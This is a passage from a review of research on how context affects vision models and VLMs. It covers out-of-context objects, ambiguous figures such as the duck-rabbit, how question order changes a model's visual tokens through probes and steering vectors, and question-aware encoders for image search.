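The decline along the classifier scale also has a fairly simple explanation. If a background that once held a bird still produces some bird-like features, those features add the most to the scores of labels with similar weights. They would raise the score of another bird, but raise a distant object's score only slightly or lower it. A distance built from those weights should predict this effect well. The result still isn't trivial, since the decline also appeared in 21 models from families that hadn't contributed to the measure. But "semantic distance" here is closer to how far apart two labels are in an image classifier than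 to how strange a person would find the picture.

None of this fully explains ContextShift's peak. The alternative scales in the other study produced a dip in the middle, the opposite shape. The obvious next experiment is to rank one set of composites by both NPMI and classifier distance and run detectors and classifiers on all of them. If the peak followed NPMI in both kinds of model, it would be due to co-occurrence. If only the detectors showed it, the cause would more likely be how they propose boxes.

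Very unlikely surroundings can stop models from recognizing an object they would otherwise recognize, and this modest finding holds despite these differences. It is much less certain that highly typical surroundings also harm recognition.

### What this suggests about vision-language models

Of the models in these studies, CLIP, from 2021, is the most similar to a current VLM. Its accuracy also declined as the semantic distance between object and background grew, so learning from captions evidently didn't stop the background from affecting what it recognised.

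CLIP differed from the other models when Bersch and colleagues ranked the composites by how similar the labels' names were, as measured by CLIP's text encoder. Most models' accuracy fell and then recovered along this ranking, but CLIP's declined overall. This suggests that training on language can change which mismatches lower a model's accuracy.

A current VLM could do better or worse than CLIP on the same pictures. Its language model can use more of the encoder's output than a single summary, so it might recognise some objects that the encoder detects but the summary loses. But the language model has also learned from text what belongs in a kitchen or on a beach, which could strengthen the scene's influence. CLIP's results can't show which effect is larger.

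A useful comparison would show a VLM the same object, both sharp and blurred, on its original background, an unlikely one and plain grey. The background should affect the answer a lot when the object is blurred and very little when it is sharp. If the model called a sharp toaster a "rock" on a beach but a toaster on plain grey, the beach background would have caused the error.

### Training on altered backgrounds

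Most engineers who work on context have tried to make detectors use more of it. *Context in object detection* (Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 265 publications and describes context as especially useful for detecting small objects. It also lists out-of-context objects as a difficulty for detectors. A change that helps detectors recognise out-of-context objects could easily make them worse at detecting small ones.

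Zlotnikov and colleagues tried the most direct remedy, showing the model objects in unusual surroundings during training. They retrained the detector YOLO26M on about 118,000 COCO photographs plus about 11,000 altered ones. They trained each version of the detector with one kind of alteration, such as new backgrounds, rotated objects or shrunken objects.

On unaltered photographs, every version missed 9% to 22% fewer objects than a model retrained without the additions, and drew 22% to 36% more boxes. The researchers also report higher average precision, but in their table that score and the number of misses per image add up to exactly 1 for every version. The two columns therefore seem to contain the same information, which is the share of target objects that the detector found.

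After training with new backgrounds, the model found about 0.02 more target objects per image than the original model. But it also drew 36% more boxes, which must mean at least 0.3 more per image, since the original model already found 0.877 targets. The other extra boxes could be correct detections of other objects in the photographs, or they could be false alarms. The table doesn't separate the two, so we can't tell whether the improvement came with more false alarms.

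The benefit on altered pictures was mostly specific to the alteration. Training with rotated objects raised the score on rotated objects from 0.594 to 0.823, where 1 means no loss compared with unaltered photographs. Training with new backgrounds raised the score on new backgrounds only from 0.346 to 0.385. (The standard version of YOLO26M had scored 0.93 in the main experiment, and the study doesn't explain why the retrained model did so much worse.)

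Zlotnikov and colleagues also report that training with new backgrounds improved performance on other kinds of alteration by 11.3 points. They compared the new model's average over four alterations with the old model's average over five, the fifth being new backgrounds, on which the old model scored very low. On the same four alterations, the averages are 0.880 and 0.872, a difference of less than one point.

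Another drawback, in principle, is that a model would learn to ignore the scene if every object appeared equally often on every background, because the scene would then carry no information about the object. In the street example, the 9-to-1 odds would become even, and the model's confidence that the blob is a car would drop from 90% to 50%. The model would recognise the blurred car less reliably, although it would do better on the clear pedestrian.

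The ContextShift experiment shows no sign of this. The version trained with new backgrounds scored slightly higher on shrunken objects than the original (0.849 against 0.815), possibly because more than 90% of its training photographs were ordinary. A larger share of altered images might change that result. A test of this would need to include small and blurred objects in their usual places as well as clear objects in strange ones.

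## Drawings that can be seen in two ways

An ambiguous figure has two correct readings, and people normally see only one at a time. In the duck-rabbit, which a German magazine printed in 1892, two long shapes are either a duck's beak or a rabbit's ears. The Necker cube is a wire cube that can be seen from above or from below, and Rubin's vase can also be seen as two faces in profile. Because the pixels stay the same, a change in the answer must come from the viewer, the question or, for a model that picks its words partly at random, chance. Moving a toaster from a kitchen to a beach, by contrast, changes most of the picture, so it's hard to tell whether a model's new answer comes from the scene or from a side effect of the editing.

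"Duck" is a valid answer to a neutral question about the duck-rabbit drawing. A model fails to switch readings only if it can't find the rabbit when asked for it.

### What makes people switch

People who don't know that a figure is ambiguous usually keep their first reading. *Children struggle beyond preschool-age in a continuous version of the ambiguous figures* cites work by Rock and Mitchener in which uninformed adults rarely reversed a figure. In a study by Girgus, Rock and Egatz, about half of adults found the second reading when they knew it existed but not what it was.

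Expecting a change may be enough to make people see one, though. In *Rapid Perceptual Switching of a Reversible Biological Figure*, 17 people watched a rotating walker for ten minutes after being told that it would change direction at random. It never did, but most of them still saw it reverse, some several hundred times, and most were surprised to learn that it hadn't. They didn't know that the figure was ambiguous, but they had a reason to look for changes and a button to press when they saw one. The walker also moved, so the result doesn't contradict the findings with still drawings.

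People have some control over the switching. *Top-down influences on ambiguous perception* reports that Pelton and Solley found more reversals when viewers of a Necker cube tried to switch than when they tried to hold one view. The reversal rate also depends on how often the cube is flashed. According to *How intermittent presentation affects conscious perceptual reversals of ambiguous figures*, Orbach and colleagues found the most reversals at 105 exposures a minute and almost none at 42. They proposed that the process behind one reading gradually becomes satiated until the other takes over. The reversal rate can also keep rising for up to three minutes, according to *A different view on the Necker cube*, so a short session may underestimate it.

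A VLM that encodes a picture once has nothing comparable that could become fatigued. If it is asked the same question forty times, each answer is based on a first look at the picture, so it is fairer to compare those answers with people's first readings than with their later ones.

Expectation can bias those first readings, as it did with Bruner and Minturn's broken "B". Familiarity may do so as well. In *Age biases the judgment rather than the perception of an ambiguous figure*, people saw the drawing that shows either a young or an old woman for half a second. The young woman was the reading of 58% of the 120 people who said they knew the figure, but of only 35% of the 126 who said they didn't. However, they answered the question about familiarity after looking, and people who saw the young woman may simply have found it easier to recognize the drawing. (Whether expectation changes seeing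 or only the report is the old dispute about cognitive penetrability.)

### An early test of twelve models

*Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images* (Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch, 2024) tested twelve models from six families, including CLIP and LLaVA-1.5, all of which are now old. The researchers collected 29 ambiguous images and altered each in 121 ways, changing its brightness, tint, resolution or rotation. To measure a model's preference, they calculated the probability it assigned to each of two labels, such as "a vase" and "two faces", and scaled the two probabilities to add up to 100%.

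On the original images, the models' average preference was 64% for the two faces, 62% for the cube seen from above and 61% for the duck. Changing the brightness, tint or resolution made little difference, while rotating the images had a larger effect.

Replacing the labels with synonyms had a larger effect than changing the prompt. Across seven prompts, such as "A photo of" and "I see a", the average for the duck stayed at 61%, and none of the twelve kinds of figure moved by more than seven points, although some individual models varied much more. With synonyms, the duck rose from 61% to 81% and the young woman from 51% to 78%. For a figure that shows either a grimacing face or a beggar, the face rose from 26% to 94%, perhaps because the new label for the beggar was the less familiar word "panhandler". The study's summary describes wording as more influential than changes to the image, but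 this is only partly true of the prompt.

These shifts seem to reflect the models' familiarity with words more than anything in the drawings. The strongest alterations left only a single colour, yet most models still had similar preferences, so part of the score can't come from the drawing.

The results for CLIP also look doubtful. Three versions gave exactly the same probabilities on the original images, although one was trained on different data and another divided images into smaller patches. Panagopoulou and colleagues attribute the agreement to the architecture, but separately trained networks hardly ever agree exactly, so an error in the test seems more likely.

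The models didn't match people very well. In an earlier study by Takashima and colleagues, 70 people viewed eight versions of Rubin's vase and favoured the vase in two of them, where the faces merged into a continuous background. The models showed no such preference. For the other figures, the human data came from three students.

### Naming one reading and naming both

Agate (2026), in *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, shows that a model's answers to a neutral question can omit one or both readings of a figure. LLaVA-1.6-7B, a small open model from 2024, described 83 figures 40 times each. One reading clearly dominated for 38 of them. For ten others, at least 95% of the descriptions gave neither reading. For example, the model always described a Necker cube as just a drawing of a cube.

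Agate then asked about those ten figures in the form "Is this an X or a Y?", and the model chose a reading for all ten. It favoured one answer at least 70% of the time for seven of them, and split about evenly on the three Necker cubes. The even split is hard to interpret, because a model that couldn't tell above from below would produce the same result by guessing. The model's first answers weren't errors, since "a wireframe drawing of a cube" is a good description.

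Naming both readings is a separate ability. In *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026) asked nine small open models, five of them from the LLaVA family, to list every animal in an image. The images were the duck-rabbit and a set of new drawings that look like a duck at one angle and a rabbit at another. Even near the angle where the two were equally likely, the LLaVA models gave at most 12% of the probability to answers that named more than one animal. LLaVA-1.5-7B was able to list two animals, since it gave such answers at least 98% of the probability when it was shown a duck and a rabbit side by side.

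The question may be part of the reason. The duck-rabbit contains one animal on either reading, and the LLaVA models usually answered "1" when asked how many objects they saw. But for a figure in which a raven and a bear occupy neighbouring regions, three of the five models gave 43% to 51% of the probability to answers naming both. A hint that the duck-rabbit contained two animals also made some models more likely to name both.

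A better question would be "What two things could this drawing show?" *Assessing Field Dependence–Independence Cognitive Abilities Through EEG-Based Bistable Perception Processing* uses a similar task with people. Participants view 50 ambiguous and 50 ordinary images, and press a button when they see one reading and again if they see a second. The ordinary images can help identify people who press twice out of habit. A model should have to name both readings, because a second button press doesn't show what the person saw.

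### Pointing to the parts

Someone who sees the rabbit should be able to point to its ears, and someone who sees the duck should be able to point to the same place as its beak. A model could learn to say "duck or rabbit" without being able to locate the ears or the beak.

*AmbiBench*, a collection of ambiguous images and videos, tests whether models can name the different readings and find their parts. Some answers are pairs such as "duck; rabbit", while other tasks involve locating something with a box. Agate reports that a small open model, InternVL3-2B, initially scored 29% on this benchmark. That single score doesn't show whether the model had trouble naming the readings or finding their parts.

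Takatsuki and colleagues tested the reverse, whether marking a part changes the reading. They moved a red circle across the duck-rabbit. The circle made "rabbit" more likely when it was near the rabbit's mouth and "duck" more likely when it was near the duck's beak. The pattern was similar in all five LLaVA models and roughly matched where people look when they see each animal. It was less clear in two of the other four models, Qwen2-VL and InstructBLIP. The experiment shows that these parts influence the answer, but it doesn't show that a model can find them when asked.

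Sometimes a model can't find a reading even when explicitly prompted. *SemVink* (2025) tested 11 VLMs on more than 1,200 images containing hidden words, objects and illusions. Even with explicit prompts, their accuracy was close to zero, but it rose above 99% when the researchers shrank the images to between 32 and 128 pixels. Shrinking changes the pixels, so the models weren't simply reading the same image differently. Still, the result shows that a prompt may not help when fine detail obscures the larger shape.

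### Recognizing the figure from memory

As with Bongard's original problems, a model may know the duck-rabbit from its training data and repeat what people say about it.

*The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) tested vision models with pictures that only resemble famous illusions, such as an ordinary duck that a person would easily recognize as a duck. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini treated most of these pictures as illusions, and nearly all of them when the prompt also called the picture a visual illusion. The set had only ten illusions, and the models are old.

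Newer models can make similar mistakes. In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in October 2026 on new drawings of 25 illusions. The set excluded ambiguous figures, but its controls are relevant here. In the Kanizsa triangle, three discs with wedges cut out make people see a triangle that isn't drawn. When Watanabe turned the wedges outwards, which removes the effect, the models still reported a triangle 90% to 100% of the time. In a preliminary check, summaries of the models' reasoning began with the illusion's name and its usual answer.

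For many other illusions, the models' answers did follow the drawing. For instance, when Watanabe reversed the surrounding shapes in the Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus figures, Sonnet's choice of the longer line or larger circle also reversed, which memory of the famous pictures can't easily explain.

Takatsuki and colleagues used an image generator to make 100 new pictures instead of using the famous duck-rabbit. Each picture was meant to look like a duck's head in one position and a rabbit's head after a quarter turn. GPT-5-nano then named the animal five times in each position, and the researchers kept the 50 pictures for which at least four of the five answers were right both times. As these pictures rotated, the preferred reading switched at a clear angle for 37 to 44 of them, depending on the model tested.

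A new picture can't be in the training data, but other pictures of the same type can. "Duck or rabbit" is the best-known pair, so new pairs of animals would be safer. People should also check the figures at the in-between angles, because GPT-5-nano's answers show only that each picture works as a duck in one position and a rabbit in another. A person may not be able to see both without turning it.

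### Switching or agreeing

If a model says yes to "Is this a duck?" and, in a separate conversation, yes to "Is this a rabbit?", it may have found both animals, or it may say yes to whatever the question suggests. Models differ in how easily a prompt can sway them. *PENDULUM* (2025) tested whether models agree with leading prompts about images, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept more of their accuracy than Llama and Janus Pro.

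A simple check is to suggest a third label that doesn't fit. The percentages below are invented and show how often three imaginary models might accept each label for the duck-rabbit:

| Suggested label | Model that finds both animals | Model that agrees with the prompt | Model that keeps one reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Rabbit | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Cat | 5% | 85% | 5% |

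Without the last row, the first two models look the same. The third label should be about as common as the others and belong to the same category, because rejecting "teapot" would be too easy. People should confirm beforehand that they can't see the third label's object in the drawing. The same check would improve Agate's forced choices. If LLaVA also picked an answer to "Is this a cat or a horse?", the fact that it chose at all would mean very little. The check would help in experiments with people too. *Changing What You See by Changing What You Know* could have given some viewers of its embossed-letter demonstration a hint about something that wasn't there.

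Takatsuki and colleagues came close to this check by keeping the hint and changing the picture. They added hints such as "It starts with 'r'" or "It's Easter" to the question. (In 1993 Brugger and Brugger had reported that Easter biased people towards the rabbit.) The hints shifted most models' answers towards the intended animal, though SmolVLM's answers barely changed. They then gave the same hints with pictures that showed only the other animal. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the first-letter hints raised the probability of the intended animal to 23–43% for ambiguous pictures, but only to 3–5% for unambiguous ones.

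This is good evidence that the model wasn't simply producing the animal that the hint pointed to. But the hints didn't name an animal, and they still influenced its output. When the picture showed only a rabbit and the hint was the letter "d", the model rejected "duck" but became less likely to output "rabbit" and more likely to output "deer", "dog" or "donkey".

Watanabe's experiment included false suggestions. For example, the prompt stated that one of two equal lines was slightly longer, then asked which looked longer. On control drawings with no illusion, when Sonnet named a side, it chose the suggested one about 84% of the time. On the illusions, where the suggestion contradicted the usual effect, the models' answers mostly followed the illusion instead. A model may therefore follow a suggestion for one picture but not for another, so the third label needs testing on every figure.

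Rejecting "cat" still doesn't prove that a model switches between the duck and the rabbit. It might recognize that the drawing fits both labels without ever interpreting its parts differently. To test this, the researcher can ask which way the animal is facing after the model accepts a label. In the usual version of the duck-rabbit, the duck faces left and the rabbit faces right. Using new figures and mirroring half of them prevents the model from relying on a remembered answer. If the model accepts "rabbit" but still gives the duck's direction, it has accepted the new label without reinterpreting the drawing.

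## How a question changes a model's internal picture of an image

Researchers often can't tell from a model's answers whether it has reinterpreted a drawing or only accepted a second name for it. If they have access to the model's features, they can check more directly whether a question changes how the model represents the picture. In many models, a question can change that representation only if it comes before the image.

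### Question first or image first

A causal mask prevents each token from drawing on later ones, so a question that follows an image can't change the image's visual tokens. The question can affect only *read-out*, when the question and answer tokens draw on some visual tokens more than others. If the question comes first, the visual tokens can draw on it in every layer of the language model.

*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) reports a direct check of the patch features, which changed only when the question came before the image. Adding a second copy of the question after the image did not change them further.

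Text that follows an image can still gather visual information for later use. In *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026), researchers gave 14 models an image followed by a series of questions. They blocked the earlier questions' tokens from attending to the image but left the words in the prompt. Accuracy on the later questions fell in every model, by 1.77 percentage points overall. The earlier questions' tokens had evidently collected useful information from the image, although the visual tokens stayed the same.

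The attention mask can be causal over only part of the sequence. *SimVLM* (2021) uses two-way attention over the opening part, which contains the image and can also contain some text. If that part includes the question, the visual tokens can attend to it even when it comes after the image.

### Marking the relevant object

In August 2026, Song and colleagues described what changes inside two small open VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, when the question comes first. Most of their images contained two or three coloured shapes, such as a red heart and a green triangle. The questions asked how many shapes had a certain property, whether any shape had it, or which shape lay on a given side of another.

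They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier used to recover information from a model's features. Given the visual tokens covering one object, the probe predicted whether the question was about that object. In Qwen's early layers, it did about as well as guessing (50%). Its accuracy then rose and peaked in the middle to late layers.

The researchers also replaced the question with text that contained no goal. They tried an empty text, a description of every object in the image, and a description of three objects that weren't in it. With all three, the probe stayed at 50% in every layer, so it couldn't predict the answer from the image alone.

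These controls don't fully rule out an effect of merely mentioning an object, because none of them named just one of the objects present. A question such as "How many shapes are red?" names a property of the relevant object, so the probe could succeed by detecting a match with the word "red". The spatial questions are better evidence, because a question such as "What shapes are above the green square?" names only the square, and the probe had to distinguish between the other two shapes.

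A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model might not use it. Song and colleagues tested this with a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that they added to the model's features while it was running. To build one, they gave the model the same image with two different questions. "How many shapes are red?" makes a red heart relevant, while "How many shapes are blue?" does not. They subtracted the heart's features under the blue question from its features under the red one. Because the pixels are identical, most of what the features encode about the heart and its position should cancel out, leaving the difference that the question made. They then averaged these differences over many images. In symbols,

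v = average of [h(object, when relevant) − h(object, when not relevant)],

where h stands for the object's features in one layer. The researchers scaled v to a length of one. Adding a multiple of v to an object's features should make the model treat the object as relevant, and subtracting it should do the opposite.

For example, one image contains one green shape and a blue cross, and the question is "How many green shapes are there?" After the researchers added the vector to the cross, the model answered "2". Among questions the model had answered correctly without steering, this worked for about 60% of counting questions and nearly all yes/no and spatial questions.

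Any large disturbance might change an answer, so Song and colleagues also tried random vectors of the same length. These did worse in every task, though they sometimes changed "yes" to "no" or a count of one to zero, which may only require damaging an object's features. Changing a count from one to two is more convincing evidence, since damage is unlikely to make the model count a blue cross as green.

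Vectors from one task usually worked in the others, but the vector from spatial questions transferred poorly to counting. Vectors built from coloured shapes also worked on 100 photographs of ordinary objects. When the question asked for the objects to the left of a bottle, steering made the model name a wine glass on the other side. The models therefore seem to have a fairly general way of marking an object as relevant, at least in simple scenes.

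### Strengthening the attribute in question

Marking the heart as relevant needn't change how the model represents its colour or shape. To measure those, Song and colleagues built a *concept vector* for each colour and shape, using 1,000 images without any text. The vector for "red" starts from the average features of red objects, subtracts the average features of all objects, and scales the result to a length of one:

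V(red) = [μ(red) − μ(all)] / |μ(red) − μ(all)|.

They then measured how far an object's features point in that direction. Each object covered 16 visual tokens, so they multiplied each token's features by the matching part of the concept vector and averaged the results:

projection = (1/16) Σ hᵢ · Vᵢ(red).

A larger projection means the features encode "red" more strongly. Compared with a text that simply listed the objects, instructions to focus on shape or colour mainly increased the projection onto whichever property they named. The list also named the objects' colours and shapes, so naming them can't account for the difference.

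In another experiment, two large shapes overlapped, and the model had to describe only the one in front or only the one behind. Asking about either object strengthened the representation of its colour and shape in the visual tokens, even though the instructions named no particular colour or shape. Projections onto colours and shapes that weren't in the picture stayed near zero. This resembles human feature attention, in which a goal strengthens the response to some properties of a scene.

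For spatial questions, the strengthening appeared several layers after the probe could first identify the relevant object. Song and colleagues suggest that the model selects the object in its middle layers and strengthens its representation of that object's attributes in later layers.

They also looked at which objects Qwen represented as similar, using 36 images of single shapes. When the question was about colour, it represented objects of the same colour as more similar and objects of the same shape as less similar. But shape remained the stronger influence under both questions. A similar but larger shift occurred in the brain-imaging experiment with shape and motion, where changing the task reversed which property mattered more.

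To find out whether the later changes affect the answer, Song and colleagues froze the relevant object's visual tokens from a chosen layer onwards, so that later layers could no longer update them. They measured the effect with the *logit gap*. A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next word before it converts the scores into probabilities. If the question is about a red heart and the other candidate is a blue cross, then

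Gap = logit("red") − logit("blue"),

ΔGap = Gap with freezing − Gap without freezing.

A negative ΔGap means that freezing made the model less confident in the correct colour. Suppose the gap is 3 without freezing, which makes "red" about 20 times as likely as "blue". If freezing reduces the gap to 1.5, ΔGap is −1.5 and "red" is only about 4.5 times as likely, but it is still the more likely answer. (These numbers are invented.)

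In the experiment, freezing the tokens reduced the final gap for both colour and shape, whichever layer it started from, even the last layers, where the strengthening was greatest. However, freezing stops every later update to those tokens, including any unrelated to colour or shape, so it can't isolate the effect of strengthening.

Song and colleagues partly addressed this gap by adding or subtracting concept vectors directly. This changed the model's confidence much more at the relevant object than at the other one, so the features at that location evidently affect the answer. It is less clear how much the natural strengthening contributes, because the researchers chose the size of the artificial change.

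InternVL3-8B produced similar results, although its steering vectors for counting and yes/no questions worked well only after the researchers removed questions containing "not" from the examples used to build them. Both models are small, and the images were mostly synthetic shapes in simple layouts. The measurements of strengthening covered only colour and shape, and the 60% success rate in counting suggests that counting also depends on other mechanisms.

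None of these tasks requires two incompatible readings of an image. A red heart is still a red heart whether the question is about its colour or its shape. The experiments show that a question can change the visual tokens inside a language model, but they don't test whether a question can make the model split a line at a crossing where it would otherwise treat the line as continuous.

### Whether the change improves the answer

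*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that text placed before an image improved the visual features for three tasks, one of which was outlining the object that a phrase described. Song and colleagues call these improvements modest.

Putting the question before the image can lower accuracy on question answering. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* tested both orders on NaturalBench, using a score that requires correct answers to every question in a related group. With the image first, accuracy levelled off near 35% once the images were legible. With the question first, accuracy was 5 percentage points lower when an image took up 64 visual tokens and 8 points lower when it took up 324.

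Putting the question before the image may improve the visual tokens, but hundreds of them then separate the question from the answer, which seems to make the question harder to use. The proposed remedy is to include the question twice, so that the copy before the image can alter the visual tokens and the copy after it is close to the answer.

A visible change in a model's features is therefore weak evidence that the model reads the image better. The change could help the model represent the image while another effect of the same prompt lowers accuracy.

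### Giving the question to the encoder

In all of these experiments, the question acts inside the language model. Some designers introduce the question earlier, so that it affects what the language model receives.

*InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the question to a small network between the vision encoder and the language model. This network, called a Q-Former, uses a fixed number of learned queries to collect information from the encoder's features and passes on one list of numbers for each query. In an earlier model, BLIP-2, the Q-Former condensed the image without receiving the question. In InstructBLIP, the question can influence what the Q-Former collects.

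The researchers trained versions with and without the instruction as an input to the Q-Former. Removing it lowered scores on all five benchmarks reported for tasks or datasets not used in training. Scores fell by 2.5 to 7.6 points with one language model and 1.0 to 15.4 points with another. The largest drop was on questions about videos.

InstructBLIP's vision encoder never receives the instruction, and its weights stayed fixed during this training. In the notation g(E(X), C), E is unchanged and the instruction affects only g. The gains therefore show that better selection from fixed features can help a lot, particularly when only limited information can pass to the language model.

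But a Q-Former can't recover a detail that the encoder has lost. Ganz, Kittenplon and colleagues (2024) made this argument for their own design, QA-ViT, in *Question Aware Vision Transformer for Multimodal Reasoning*. QA-ViT gives the question to the encoder's upper layers, where the image patches attend to the question's tokens as well as to one another. A learned weight controls how strongly the question alters the patches' features. The weight starts at zero, so training begins with the encoder's original behaviour.

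QA-ViT improved LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM from 2023, by 0.8 points on VQAv2, a set of general questions about photographs, and by 1.7 points on TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs. On VizWiz, whose questions come from blind people, it gained 2.6 points. The researchers also added QA-ViT to simpler systems with language models of three sizes:

| Language model | Gain on VQAv2 | Gain on TextVQA |
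|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-base (smallest) | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Flan-T5-large | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Flan-T5-xl (largest) | 0.8 | 2.3 |

The gains shrank as the language model grew, but they shrank more slowly for questions about writing in the image. Ganz and colleagues take this as a sign of two different problems. A stronger language model can make better use of the features it receives, but it can't restore small lettering that the encoder dropped. Their explanation is plausible, although the encoder might also preserve small lettering in a form that even the largest of these language models can't easily use.

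QA-ViT also adds new weights, which could raise scores by themselves. To check, the researchers trained a version that received the same fixed text in place of every question. With Flan-T5-large, this version gained 0.1 points on VQAv2 and 1.1 on TextVQA, while the version that received the real questions gained 2.0 and 4.0. Most of the improvement therefore came from the questions.

Giving the question to the encoder's lower layers instead reduced the same two scores by 2.1 and 3.0 points. Ganz and colleagues think those layers extract basic visual details that any question may need. QA-ViT brought little benefit to InstructBLIP, which already selects features according to the question. It added 0.3 to 0.4 points on VQAv2 and 1.0 to 1.2 on TextVQA, but lowered VizWiz scores by 0.1 to 0.4. If the encoder regularly lost details that these questions need, we might expect a larger gain, unless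 those details are already lost before the upper layers.

### The cost of looking for something

A goal can also change how a model processes an image without being put into words. Luo, Roads and Love (2020) tested this in *The Costs and Benefits of Goal-Directed Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* using VGG-16, an older image classifier that applies many small pattern detectors, or filters, across an image. They inserted a layer of 512 weights partway through the network, one for each filter at that stage. Each weight could strengthen, weaken or switch off its filter across the whole image.

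They trained these weights separately for 200 target categories, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. A number α set how much the target counted during training. At α = 0.001, all 1,000 categories counted equally. At 0.5, the target counted as much as the other 999 combined, and at 1, only the target counted.

Focusing more on the target raised both the hit rate and the rate of false alarms, in which the network marked an absent target as present. Sensitivity (d′), which takes both rates into account, first rose and then fell. It was highest at α = 0.5 for ordinary photographs and for blended pairs of photographs. For photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, the best setting tested was α = 0.999.

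Their example was a famous photograph of a dalmatian that many people can't find without a hint. VGG-16's top label for it was "shower curtain", with a probability of 5%. With the weights for "dalmatian", the top label was "dalmatian", at 55%. This example can't show whether the model recognized the dog or was only biased toward the label, because the weights for "zebra" might have produced "zebra" from the same patches. The full experiments are better evidence because they included pictures without the target.

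Luo and colleagues also compared their method with retraining the network's last layer for each target, a common way to adapt a classifier. The 512 weights gave higher sensitivity than retraining the last layer's roughly 4.1 million. The researchers suggest that the final layer is too late to reshape the features for the task, whereas a change in the middle of the network can affect every later layer. Their network had no language model to select information later, so the comparison may not apply to a VLM.

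### Similarity under a stated condition

Image search makes the choice between task-blind and task-aware features especially clear. A search for pictures similar to a white laptop could return other laptops, other white things or other desks. Vaze, Carion and Misra (2023), in *GeneCIS*, built a benchmark in which a text condition specifies what kind of similarity matters. They write the similarity between a target image and a reference image as

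f(I_target; I_reference, c),

where c is the condition. Ordinary image similarity leaves c out, so the model's training determines which properties count.

GeneCIS has four tasks, each of which pairs a reference image with a condition. The condition is to focus on an attribute, change an attribute, focus on an object or change an object. For example, if the reference image shows a white laptop and the condition is "color", the model should find another white laptop among ten pictures. The wrong choices include laptops of other colours and white objects that aren't laptops, so it is hard to succeed by using only the picture or only the condition.

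CLIP did poorly. Its first choice was right 11.5% of the time when it used only the reference image and 8.1% when it used only the text, compared with about 7.5% for guessing. Averaging the image and text features raised accuracy to 12.6%. Vaze and colleagues then trained a small network to combine the features, using 1.6 million examples derived from image captions, and reached 16.8%.

Better general recognition helped very little. Across versions of CLIP, a 10-point gain on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, corresponded to a gain of only about one point on GeneCIS. The benchmark's designers acknowledge that some GeneCIS labels are wrong, so the maximum possible score may be below 100%.

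In *FocalLens*, Hsieh, Vasu and colleagues (2025) converted an instruction such as "What is the background in the image?" into one additional token, which CLIP's vision encoder processes together with the image patches. They trained the model on images with several questions each, bringing the features for each question closer to the text of the correct answer. The same photograph therefore gets different features for different questions.

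They demonstrated the effect with pictures of single shapes in four colours and four forms. The score is 100 when every matching picture ranks above all the others:

| Pictures count as similar if they share | CLIP | FocalLens |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 57.1 | 87.3 |
| Shape | 90.2 | 93.5 |
| Colour and shape | 99.4 | 99.99 |

The last row helps explain the first. If CLIP's features had lost the colours, it would have confused a red square with a blue one and scored about 25 for matching both properties. CLIP must have encoded the colours, but shape had more influence on the distances between its features. The task-blind features here contained colour but gave it too little weight, a selection problem much like the one with the strong "laptop" feature in the Bongard example.

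On GeneCIS's two focus tasks, FocalLens found the right picture within three attempts 43.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for CLIP. Nearly all of this gain came from the task of focusing on an object, where the score rose from 25.8% to 43.7%. On the task of focusing on an attribute, it rose only from 43.1% to 43.3%. FocalLens also had more training than the original CLIP, which may account for part of the improvement.

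The condition didn't help everywhere. FocalLens was worse than CLIP at matching types of flower (80.2 against 83.9) and aircraft (21.4 against 26.0), though better with cars and food. On MMVP-VLM, a test of details that CLIP often misses, the average rose from 20.7% to 30.4%. The paper's table shows no change for orientation and a fall from 46.7% to 20.0% for structure, although Hsieh and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across all categories. The scores move in steps of about 6.7 points, which suggests each category has only 15 items, so the fall for structure could represent just four.

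They also built a version from a full VLM, which condensed its response to the image and instruction into one set of features. This version scored 99.9 at matching colours but only 14.5 at finding pictures of the same person, where the version built from CLIP scored 46.8. A face contains much more than a short text answer can express, so features trained through text may discard what distinguishes one person from another.

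Later methods use VLMs more directly. *Training-free Conditional Image Embedding Framework Leveraging Large Vision Language Models* (2025) obtains features by prompting a VLM to describe the image in one word with regard to the condition. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) trains a larger model to compare images according to a text prompt. Without training on the GeneCIS benchmark, the model performed about as well as the best method trained on it.

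### One encoding for every task, or one for each

In practice, a task-aware encoder seems to help most when no later step can adapt a general description of the image to the task. In image search, a simple distance between two sets of features includes shape even when the user only wants to match colour, and adding the condition to CLIP's encoder raised the colour score by 30 points. In a VLM, the language model can pick out much of what the question needs, and QA-ViT added only about one to three points to LLaVA-1.5.

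Features that don't depend on the task are much easier to reuse. A picture library with a million photographs can encode each one once and store the results. If the encoder also takes a condition as input, 50 conditions could require 50 million encodings. Similarly, a VLM can reuse its processed visual tokens for a second question if the image comes first in the prompt, but it has to process the image again if the question comes first.

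Selecting features after the image is encoded can keep most of this saving. *Conditional Similarity Networks* (Veit, Belongie and Karaletsos, 2016) trained one set of features with a separate mask for each kind of similarity. Each mask strengthens some features and suppresses others, so the same stored features can serve several kinds of search. This worked better than training a separate network for each kind, but it covered only kinds of similarity chosen in advance. *CLAY* (2026) accepts new conditions as text and adapts the comparison to them without encoding the stored images again.

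Both arrangements can lose detail. A task-blind encoder may drop small lettering before anyone asks about it, and a mask cannot recover it. A task-aware encoder may preserve the lettering when a question mentions it but weaken details needed for the next question. A search system could reduce both risks by using stored features to find a few hundred candidates, then re-encoding only those candidates with the condition.

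A task-aware encoder also receives the wording of the task, so two phrasings of the same question could produce different visual features and, through them, different answers. Higher accuracy on a benchmark wouldn't reveal this unwanted change unless the benchmark included several phrasings of the same question.

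## When the form of a question changes the answer

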